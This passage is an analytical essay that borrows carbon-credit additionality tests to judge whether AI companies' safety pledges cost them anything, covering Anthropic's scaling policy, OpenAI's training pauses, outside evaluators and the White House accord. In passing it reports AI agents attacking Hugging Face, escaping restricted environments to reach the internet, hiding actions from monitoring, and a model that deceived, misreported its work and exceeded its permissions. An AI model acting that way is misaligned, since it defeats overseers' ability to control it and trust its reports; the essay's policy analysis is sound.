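Its main complaint about the evidence is that the researchers worked from documents and hardly spoke to the developers of more than 7,000 projects, who would have told them that good projects in poor countries often stall even when they look profitable on paper, and that clean energy projects "do not 'just happen anyway'". The objection is reasonable because the study rates whole project types, and such ratings can't show which individual projects had run into trouble. But developers have an interest in saying they needed the credits, so asking them would repeat the weakness of the barrier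 test.

The Indian wind study is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it compares wind farms that were built. If practical obstacles usually stop such projects, IETA would have to explain why developers in the same state and year completed smaller farms on worse sites without credits. The model of Chinese manufacturers is more favorable to the industry because it suggests that most registered companies needed the support.

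IETA also argues that many projects, particularly in Africa, stalled when the CDM market declined, and that this shows they were additional. This is good evidence for those projects, as long as nothing else went wrong at the same time. But it is little help in judging the projects that went ahead, most of which were in China and India.

Other points in the letter are weaker. IETA accuses the researchers of ignoring the CDM's audits and public scrutiny, but they had read audit reports and described how auditors' work improved. IETA also cites a UNFCCC estimate that each dollar of public money invested in the CDM attracted ten dollars of private investment. But if developers would have built the projects anyway, most of that private investment would have happened without the public money.

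The two sides agree on more than the letter's tone suggests. IETA concedes that the CDM's treatment of energy projects was imperfect, and says it has long wanted to replace hypothetical tests of individual projects with performance benchmarks and lists of project types that qualify automatically. Someone would still have to decide which types to list, and the decision on large dams would be an early test of how strict the list was.

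## Could an investment or barrier test show that an AI safety pledge costs the company anything?

The Board had to decide whether a developer would have built a wind farm without credits. The corresponding question for an AI company is whether it would have taken a safety measure if it hadn't pledged to. If a company was already testing its models for dangerous abilities and planned to continue, a pledge to test them doesn't change what the company does, however useful the tests are.

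People have objected informally for years that AI companies pledge to do things they would do anyway. When leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, a note from the law firm Slaughter and May, *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, mentioned that the companies would be doing the promised testing anyway. In December 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it "would be insane" for a major AI company not to test its models before release.

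Nobody appears to have applied anything like the CDM's investment or barrier test to AI pledges, so using the tests here is an untried analogy. Existing scorecards check whether companies kept their promises, not whether keeping them cost anything.

The investment test could at best show that a safety measure loses money. A company whose leaders care about safety might accept the loss without a pledge, much as a state-owned power company might build an unprofitable wind farm. Still, a measure that loses money is more likely to need a pledge than one that pays for itself.

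### What a company gets for pledging

The most valuable reward for a pledge would be for rivals to hold back too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. If both keep this promise, it won't put either company at a disadvantage to the other.

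*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models companies racing to dominate a market with AI. In the model, voluntary commitments benefit society in every short-race scenario, provided that other companies or an institution punish those who break them. A company that breaks a promise made on social media faces embarrassment but no set penalty.

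A pledge may also ease legal pressure on a company. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked for an injunction to stop it deploying new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. A company that already lets outsiders check its models can argue more strongly against such an injunction, and perhaps against stricter laws.

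A pledge can also help a company's reputation. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take much more interest in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. thezvi likes this dynamic but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will name a practice whether or not it influenced them. Companies likewise have reason to give the most flattering explanation of what they do.

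None of these rewards has a market price. That matters for the counterpart of ΔIRR, the amount that pledging adds, but not for the basic investment test, which leaves out credit income anyway. Suppose a measure loses $20m a year on its own and a rival's restraint would be worth $500m a year to the company. The pledge is worth making if it raises the chance of that restraint by more than 4 percentage points. An outsider can't tell whether it raises the chance by 3 points or 5, and the company probably can't either.

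Even the basic test is harder to apply to an AI safety pledge than to a CDM wind farm, which sells power to the grid and credits to a different buyer, so the two sources of revenue are separate. An AI company may win a customer because its systems are secure or because it publicly promised to secure them. Only revenue won by the security itself belongs in a calculation of what the measure would earn without the pledge, but both kinds appear in the accounts as subscriptions.

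### Which measures pay for themselves?

An AI company that halts a training run or withholds a finished model is the closest match to a chemical plant that destroys its waste gas. The company has already paid for staff and computing, and it delays or gives up the income. Most other safety measures protect revenue to some extent.

| Measure | Main cost | What the company gains without a pledge |
|---|---|---|
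| Halting a training run | Idle computing, later release | Time to repair faults |
| Withholding a finished model | Lost sales | Fewer lawsuits and dissatisfied customers |
| Monitoring its own AI systems | Computing | Fewer accidents and break-ins |
| Blocking dangerous requests | Computing, some refused customers | Fewer lawsuits and scandals |
| Protecting models from theft | Staff, slower research | Trade secrets stay secret |
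| Hosting outside evaluators | Staff time, risk of leaks | Help in finding faults |

A company that has spent heavily on a model would try to stop rivals from stealing it even without a pledge. It also does not want its systems to attack other people's computers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls AI models going rogue "an actual business risk".

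For security and misuse filters, the question is therefore how much a company does beyond what its own interests justify. Suppose $100m a year of security spending would pay for itself, and the company pledges to meet a standard that costs $140m a year. Only the extra $40m needs explaining, just as the factory choosing a boiler should count only the extra cost of the efficient model. If the company reports the full $140m as the cost of its pledge, it is including $100m that it would have spent anyway.

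Anthropic (2026) gives an example of how the cost can rise with the standard. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It says it did this alone and "at reasonable costs". It also cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the standard needed to protect against the most capable spy agencies as "currently not possible".

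The first step of the CDM tool, which excludes whatever the law requires, is easy to apply to AI safety pledges. According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A company's pledge to publish one now adds little to its legal obligations.

### How a profitable measure can look like a sacrifice

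Suppose a company spends $40m a year on monitoring its AI systems. It believes that without the monitoring there would be a 10% chance each year of an incident costing it $600m in repairs, damages and lost customers, which is an expected loss of $60m a year. If monitoring prevents that loss, the company is $20m a year better off and would have bought the monitoring without any pledge. But it tells the public that the chance of an incident is only 5%.

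| | What the company believes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of monitoring | $40m | $40m |
| Yearly chance of an incident | 10% | 5% |
| Expected loss avoided | $60m | $30m |
| Net gain | +$20m | −$10m |

On the reported figures, the company appears to be giving up $10m a year for everyone's safety. Varying the inputs by 10%, as the CDM required, would not reveal the problem. If the cost were 10% lower and the avoided loss 10% higher, the monitoring would still cost $36m and save only $33m.

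Experience wouldn't quickly expose a wrong estimate either. An unmonitored company has a 59% chance of getting through five years without an incident if the true risk is 10% a year, and a 77% chance if it is 5%. Five years without an incident would be weak evidence of which estimate was right, and a company that does monitor its systems never finds out what would have happened without monitoring. For a wind farm, a sceptic can at least compare the forecast with the power the farm later produced.

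The Indian developers who gave different figures to their banks suggest another check, which is to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells the public. Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Such a company wants investors to believe that safety spending protects the business, and everyone else to believe that it is a sacrifice. Both can be true, since monitoring may reduce this year's profit and protect the company over ten years. But a prospectus that put the risk at 10% would contradict the public figure of 5%.

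### Who could check the costs?

Published costs are scarce. *OpenAI приостановила разработку новых нейросетей из-за риска потери контроля*, a Ukrainian news report from 24tv.ua on an OpenAI announcement of August 2026, cites a preliminary estimate that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the model. Monitoring would then cost $40m a year if running the model costs $200m, as in the example, or $200m if it costs $1bn. The percentage shows that monitoring is a substantial expense, but not whether OpenAI would have paid for it anyway.

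Someone with access to OpenAI's computing records could check the 20%, and a financial auditor could check the payroll of a safety team. Lost revenue is much harder to verify. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. To check this, an auditor would need the sales forecast Anthropic made before each decision, and would have to trust it. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has its hand forced in ways that are not obvious.

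The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic are better placed than most to check costs because they can see internal systems. They can't see customer data, though, so they could confirm that a safeguard uses a lot of computing without knowing how many customers it drove away. Experts also worry about the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. CDM developers also chose their own auditors, and the results were poor.

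### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI interrupted training twice in the late summer of 2026. In July, during a test, hundreds of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, Altman announced a pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

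Altman presented the pause as something OpenAI had "always said" it would do if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety work, so OpenAI was acting on an earlier promise of a sort. But the company also said the Hugging Face attack had influenced the decision, and its new model, Astra, looked capable of serious cyberattacks. Even without a pledge, a company would have had good reason to secure its systems before training such a model further.

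The hold on the largest run may be a better candidate for additionality, since OpenAI kept it in place while testing the new controls on smaller runs. But any company would want to know that its controls work before starting a very expensive run, so OpenAI might have held the run even without a pledge.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, which OpenAI fixed before resuming. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its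 agents.

The pause looks more like a stop for necessary repairs than a sacrifice. At most, part of it was additional, as with a dam that would have been built later without carbon credits. If OpenAI would have paused for eight days to make the repairs anyway, a pledge could explain only the other three days.

A pause also costs less than its length suggests, because the company keeps selling its existing models. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5m a day until its successor replaces it. An 11-day delay costs $55m if the successor arrives on schedule. If the successor is also 11 days late, the company sells the new model for as long as planned and loses little, unless customers leave during the delay. They may well be able to switch to a rival, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with a competitor that was speeding up.

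### A finished model that OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This appears to be the costliest kind of measure, because the company had already trained the model and was giving up its sales. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as speaking of a "trade-off".

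But the faults would have bothered customers too. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and did things it didn't have permission to do. OpenAI meant to build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. A firm that lets an AI system change its software needs to know what the system changed. If enough customers would have rejected the model, withholding it was ordinary quality control.

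OpenAI also kept part of the model's value, because it planned to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6, as Asianet Newsable reported. Only the sales lost through the delay and any wasted training therefore count as a cost. OpenAI was also under pressure at the time, with the Florida injunction request pending and a Senate hearing on rogue AI due the same week.

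Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did give something up. Anthropic launched a competing model on the day the news came out, which made a delay more expensive. OpenAI's model also fixed some of its predecessor's problems, such as "laziness", so some customers would probably have liked it. The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's forecast, made before the decision, of how the model would sell with its faults. A forecast of strong sales would be good evidence that OpenAI gave something up, though liability or the threat of regulation might still explain why.

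### Evaluators inside the company

The evaluator promises are easier to judge because there is a record of what the companies did before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the preceding year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The pledge therefore deserves credit only for what it added to this existing outside review.

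In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

Hosting six people costs a large company very little. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the number should grow as models become more capable. The evaluators may also save OpenAI money by doing work it would presumably have paid a consultant to do. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times'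 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Reviewers' freedom to publish is more likely to be a real concession. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Companies don't usually bargain hard over terms that wouldn't hurt them. Their resistance is better evidence than a company's own estimate of its sacrifice, because neither company stood to gain from the public learning about it.

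The pledge may not have made the difference. A White House accord called for similar steps across the industry after Anthropic made its promise and before METR arrived, so government pressure might have produced the same result a little later. The summer's incidents had also made outside scrutiny hard to refuse. I think these pressures weaken the case for crediting the pledge, but Anthropic still deserves some credit for making it before the accord.

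thezvi thinks that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because protecting intellectual property makes it "expensive and annoying". Model architecture, for example, is off limits to METR. This is what we would expect if the access is costly. The most expensive part of a pledge is the most likely to be additional and also the most likely to go missing, so an assessor should test what the company did and not what it announced.

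If public interest in AI safety fades, and with it the reward for pledging, the evaluators could provide a check like the one for landfill flares after credit prices fell. If Anthropic then ends their access, it probably let them in for the reward. If it keeps them, it may have wanted them all along, or it may be keeping its word. A sincere company can therefore look less additional than a cynical one.

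### "We can't do this alone"

AI companies often cite competition as their reason for not taking a safety measure. In the CDM's terms, this is a barrier claim, because the company says it would act if doing so didn't help its rivals.

Anthropic made the claim formally in 2026. Earlier versions of its safety policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC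 Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether earlier commitments of this kind had ever implied pausing even if other developers did not. Anthropic's own account suggests they had, since the company describes its old policy as requiring safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

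Its argument for the change is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe.

In the barrier test, the measure would be delaying a dangerous model until its safeguards are adequate, and the incentive would be assurance that rivals will do the same. The company must face a barrier that prevents the delay but leaves an alternative open, and the incentive must overcome that barrier.

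Anthropic's claim is more specific than the obvious point that competition exists. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the barrier is a forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* in 2024 that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about what staying in the race requires.

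Whether competition would stop a safety measure depends on the measure's size. Competition did not stop Anthropic from introducing the ASL-3 safeguards or promising to admit evaluators, or OpenAI from pausing for 11 days. These examples count against any general claim that an AI company can't act alone. They are much weaker evidence about a year-long pause, during which a company could lose most of its customers.

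Anthropic can continue the safeguards it can manage alone, so an alternative clearly remains open. This part of the test is as easy to pass as it was for most CDM projects.

Whether rivals' restraint would remove the barrier is more interesting, because Anthropic has said in advance what it would do. Under the February policy, it will delay a highly capable model as needed in two situations:

- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead;
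- it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. If a rival merely adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

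These conditions make the claim more credible, because they give outsiders something to hold the company to. But Anthropic decides whether they apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to do so. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, points out that it is very difficult to judge a competitor's models or be confident that its safeguards are weaker. A company may wrongly conclude that it can lower its own safeguards without adding to the risk.

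Anthropic presents RAND's finding about security alongside competition, but security is a different barrier. If no company can yet keep out the best spy agencies, a promise of restraint from OpenAI would not change that. RAND thinks companies would probably need help from the national security community to keep them out.

### What would support the claim?

Much of the competition barrier is a cost, like the shortage of technicians at the wind farm. If a three-month pause would lose the company customers worth $2bn to rivals, it should enter $2bn in the investment test. A board paper written before the decision, with that estimate and the evidence for it, would be far more persuasive than a general statement about the AI race.

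Anthropic's remaining argument is that pausing alone would make the world less safe. No payment would compensate for that, so it can't go into the investment test. It isn't really a barrier either, because a barrier stops a company that wants to pause, and a company that believes a solo pause would do harm has a reason not to want one.

Past pauses could provide some evidence. If large customers left OpenAI in August and September and named the pauses as the reason, that would support the claim. If hardly anyone left, that would weaken the claim for short pauses but leave it open for long ones.

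Another useful sign is whether a company supports rules that would remove the barrier. Amodei has called for mandatory third-party testing and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such rules would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so a company that used competition as a pretext would have little reason to want them. But a company risks little by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass, and Amodei mentions that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would suit it.

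Part of the barrier may be legal. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI are "legally challenging" and will need government support. If competition law prevents companies from agreeing to slow down, they need a government to remove that barrier, because money can't. A company could support its claim that the law stands in the way by publishing the legal advice it received, or by asking the authorities for permission and reporting their answer.

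Evaluators could help companies judge their rivals. METR now works inside Anthropic and has examined OpenAI's systems in a pilot review. If both companies allowed it, METR could tell each whether the other's safeguards were at least as strong as its own, without revealing how they work. Anthropic would then find it harder to say that it lacked the information to tell when its conditions for a delay applied.

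## Could counting who already does it show whether an AI pledge adds anything?

An outsider who can't tell what a safety measure costs an AI company can still count how many of its competitors take the same measure. If most of them do so without having pledged to, the company's pledge probably changes little.

### How many companies have published risk thresholds?

Many AI companies publish a safety policy for their most capable models. A typical policy sets risk thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities (such as helping a novice make a biological weapon) that would oblige the company to strengthen its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies published by December 2025. The table's last column marks the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026.

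| Element of the policy | All 12 companies | The six accord signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | 6 |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 | 6 |
| Protection of models from theft | 11 | 6 |
| Risk thresholds | 9 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | 5 |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 4 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | 4 |

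By this count, 75% of the companies have risk thresholds, but the count excludes companies without a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight more companies that had promised a policy under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four others joined later. Six of the eight had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. The nine companies with thresholds are 45% of all 20. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers outside the Seoul group, lowers the share to 41%.

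Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. Of the 16 original Seoul signatories, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), and all three policies included risk thresholds. Nineteen months later, nine companies had them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine leading companies, found that five had a published policy in June 2026.

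Outside testing before release is harder to count because companies mean different things by it. In its policy, OpenAI promises independent tests only if it thinks a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic promises to ask outside experts for input. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and that OpenAI's testers finished only after staff had been using the model widely. A loose definition would include all three companies, but one that required unpaid testers to finish before anyone used the model might well include none.

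Companies also have other reasons to let outsiders test their models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A count taken after the order would partly measure companies' response to it.

### Where should the cutoff be?

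Suppose a company pledges to let outsiders test its models before release, and three of its ten competitors already do so. The CDM counted a measure as common only if its share exceeded 20% and there were more than three similar cases. Outside testing has a 30% share but only three cases, so it counts as uncommon. If just one more competitor adopted it, it would count as common.

The "more than three" rule seldom matters among hundreds of power plants. Among ten competitors it decides the case, because at least four of them (40%) must have adopted a measure for it to count as common. Among five competitors the cutoff is 80%, and among three no measure could ever count as common. The percentages in the CDM's successor make a measure count as common too easily in groups this small. Among ten competitors, one adopter would exceed its suggested cutoff of 3%, and two would exceed its maximum of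 16%.

A threshold of one half would be easier to defend. If the competitors resemble the pledging company, the share of them that take the measure unprompted is a rough estimate of the chance that this company would have done the same, so a share above one half means it probably would have. The CDM had reason to be stricter, since every wrong approval added to emissions. Giving an AI pledge too much credit does less direct harm, though it may lead a government to delay a law. With so few companies, an assessor should publish the count alongside the verdict, whatever the threshold.

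Counting companies also gives small developers as much weight as large ones. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, counts as much as OpenAI in METR's comparison because it has a policy with risk thresholds. But Magic promises a full system of tests for dangerous abilities only once its models score above 50% on a particular programming benchmark. Until then, the policy may have little effect on what Magic does.

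An assessor should therefore also count adoption by share of frontier computing, the computing power that companies use to train and run the most capable models. The three competitors that allow outside testing make up 30% of the companies, however much of that computing they have. If they have 60% of it, most frontier models already get tested, but if they have 6%, hardly any do.

Weighting by computing also makes the count harder to manipulate. A company that wants its pledge to look unusual could argue that the field includes ten small start-ups, none of which uses outside testers. Counting them would cut the share of companies from 30% to 15%. If the start-ups together have 2% of the computing, the weighted share would fall only from 60% to 59%.

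Measuring shares by computing can't replace counting companies, though. AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use, and if one company had more than half of it, that company's choice alone would decide what was common. When the two shares differ, the share among companies of similar size is probably the better guide to what the pledging company would have done, because those companies have similar customers and regulators.

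### Narrow and broad definitions

CDM developers made their wind farms look unusual by comparing them with few others, and AI companies could make a measure look unusual by defining it narrowly. Nine of the 12 companies METR covers have risk thresholds. But METR notes that only xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, so if the measure were defined as "numerical risk thresholds", only two of the 12 would have it.

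A measure can be described even more narrowly, so that only one company could have taken it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that METR would assess alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Described this specifically, the measure is new, and nobody else could have taken it because the training run is OpenAI's. More broadly, it is an example of outside experts examining the company's models, which they have done for years.

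A broad definition has the opposite effect. All 12 policies contain something that METR classes as accountability. Cohere's includes the chief executive giving the chief scientist authority to decide whether a product is ready. Anthropic promised to have a third party check about once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. If both count as the same measure, a pledge to bring in outside auditors looks common, although few companies had made one.

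The assessor, not the company, should therefore write the definition, preferably before looking at who meets it. A useful rule would be to include only details that affect safety, such as whether an auditor can publish without permission, and to leave out details like the name of the training run.

### Do companies that acted on the pledge count?

The Seoul commitments show how much this choice affects the result. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety policy, three before the summit and nine after it. The table applies the CDM's cutoffs in three ways.

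| Who counts | Companies | With a policy | Share | Common? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, December 2025 | 20 | 12 | 60% | Yes |
| Everyone except the nine that followed | 11 | 3 | 27% | No |
| Original signatories at the time of the summit | 16 | 3 | 19% | No |

Leaving the nine signatories out of the count follows the CDM's practice of leaving out credited wind farms. Even if the other eight signatories all published safety policies tomorrow, the assessor would still count only the three early companies. The test requires more than three, so safety policies would stay "uncommon" even with every signatory publishing one.

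If the count includes companies that made the pledge, the pledge will look more redundant the more of them keep it. Suppose the nine companies published their policies only because of the Seoul commitments. An assessor who used the December 2025 count would find that publishing a policy was common and wrongly conclude that the commitments added nothing.

The assessor can avoid much of the difficulty by specifying which pledge is being judged. For a new pledge made in 2026, the nine companies should count because they already had their policies, whatever their reasons for writing them. For the Seoul commitments, the right count is the one from before the talks, when no company could have been responding to them.

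### Fixing the date

A count fixed before negotiations began would avoid both problems, but it would miss adoption that was coming anyway. METR had been promoting safety policies since 2023, and laws requiring them were on the way. Without the Seoul summit, the number of companies with policies might still have grown from three in May 2024 to six or seven by the end of 2025. Measuring from the fixed count would attribute all of the actual increase to the summit.

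Companies that never signed could show what signatories would have done without the pledge. DeepSeek and Alibaba were outside the Seoul group, and neither had a policy by June 2026, whereas 60% of the signatories had one by December 2025. But three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai) hadn't published one by December 2025, so signing made no visible difference among these five Chinese companies. The gap between signatories and others may therefore depend more on where a company is based than on whether it signed, though five companies are far too few to settle this.

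A fixed count date also gives companies a reason to delay adopting a measure. Suppose that three of ten companies already use outside testers, three more plan to start in the spring, and governments announce an autumn summit with a count on 1 September. If the three go ahead, six of the ten will have the measure, and a pledge to adopt it will seem to add little. If they wait until after the summit, only three will have it, and the other seven can all present outside testing as a concession. The delay will also mean that three companies release models for half a year without outside tests. A company could also drop a measure before the count and pledge to restore it afterwards.

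The Board faced a similar dilemma over Chinese wind tariffs, but the temptation is probably weaker for AI companies. A CDM developer could lose millions of yuan a year by failing the additionality test, while an AI company would lose some praise. Companies also like to be first, and postponing a useful test carries its own risks. An assessor could still reduce the temptation by choosing a date before anyone knew of the talks and counting any measure a company had taken at any point in the two years before that date.

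### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It has four layers, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use;
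2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The AI Safety Index provides a convenient fixed date because its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit outside evaluators. The index doesn't cover Nvidia, so the best evidence for that company is METR's comparison from December 2025.

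| Layer | What the six companies had before | Already common? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | All six had policies covering cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Yes, on paper |
| Internal checking team | Something similar at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia | Borderline |
| Outside auditor | A regular review promised at Anthropic, conditional testing at OpenAI | No |
| Board committee | A safety committee at OpenAI | No |

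The first layer added the least. Its newest part is the promise to monitor alignment and stop models from hacking into systems. In December 2025, only Google DeepMind and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control among the main risks their policies covered, though Meta had added loss of control by the following summer. But after the incidents of 2026, all six companies had strong reasons to watch for these problems even without an accord.

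The count for the second layer depends on how generous the assessor is. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews safeguards, but the company's leaders can override it. Nvidia describes separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in a model's development. The Future of Life Institute found no audit mechanism at Google DeepMind and no advisory, audit or oversight body at xAI. It also recommended that Meta establish audits of its framework.

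The outside auditor and the board committee are the most likely to be additional. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta's policy gives its board no power over releases. Among METR's 12 companies, Naver and Microsoft also have their boards help oversee the policy, but neither signed the accord. Including them would make board oversight look a little more common.

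Even so, companies might have adopted an uncommon measure without the pledge. The Future of Life Institute mentions that an Illinois bill, SB 315, requires independent audits, so some companies might have had to hire an auditor even without the accord. It is also hard to tell whether the accord led to OpenAI's agreements with evaluators. After the accord, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said that these supported its commitments under the accord, but it also pointed to years of earlier work with outside evaluators.

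The first remark doesn't establish that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, although ITPro reads it as an admission of this. A company can mention an accord that its existing plans happen to satisfy, and Altman had promised before the signing to admit evaluators. The four agreements also don't all match the third layer equally well. As the accord calls for, Apollo and METR will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

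It is also unclear how much the signatories promised. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, names no auditors and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. A former US government negotiator, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, points out that the signatories only "believe each company should" implement the four layers. They use the word "will" once, for regular meetings on standards and best practices. If only that firm promise counts, four of the six signatories were already keeping it, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on standards and best practices.

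### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models have to meet the safety duties in the EU's AI Act whether they sign or not. The code mainly offers them a way to show that they comply, so the law may account for much of what signatories do.

Most of the code's main requirements resemble what companies already had on paper. METR quotes passages of the code beside the 12 company policies, which makes the comparison fairly easy:

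| Requirement in the code | Policies with something similar, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Clear responsibilities for managing risk | 12 of 12 |
| Measurable tiers of risk | 9 of 12 have risk thresholds |
| Tests at set points in a model's life | 9 of 12 |
| No further development unless the risk is acceptable | 8 of 12 |
| State-of-the-art efforts to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 |

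A count from December 2025 would come too late to be fair, however, because some companies had by then revised their policies with the code in view. Google DeepMind, for example, promises in its policy to check whether the policy is appropriate "for the management of systemic risk", which is the EU's term. The count should use a date before drafting of the code began in autumn 2024. By then, at least three companies had policies with risk thresholds and others had promised them at Seoul. The code therefore deserves little credit for the idea of risk thresholds, but it may deserve more for the spread and wording of later ones.

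Its details are more likely to be additional. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. Microsoft planned to reassess its models that often and Naver aimed to test every three months, but testing a model is not the same as reporting the results to a regulator. Signatories must also reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by hiding what it can do.

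Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't help much, because companies can publish a policy without signing the code, and signing evidently doesn't guarantee that they will. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, yet its published policy has risk thresholds and a promise to stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk. Mistral signed but had published no policy by June 2026, although it may have sent one to the AI Office.

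### A policy is easier to copy than to carry out

All these counts are based mainly on documents. A wind farm in the CDM's count existed and produced power, while a company enters METR's count by publishing a short policy document. METR warns that listing a policy does not mean endorsing its substance.

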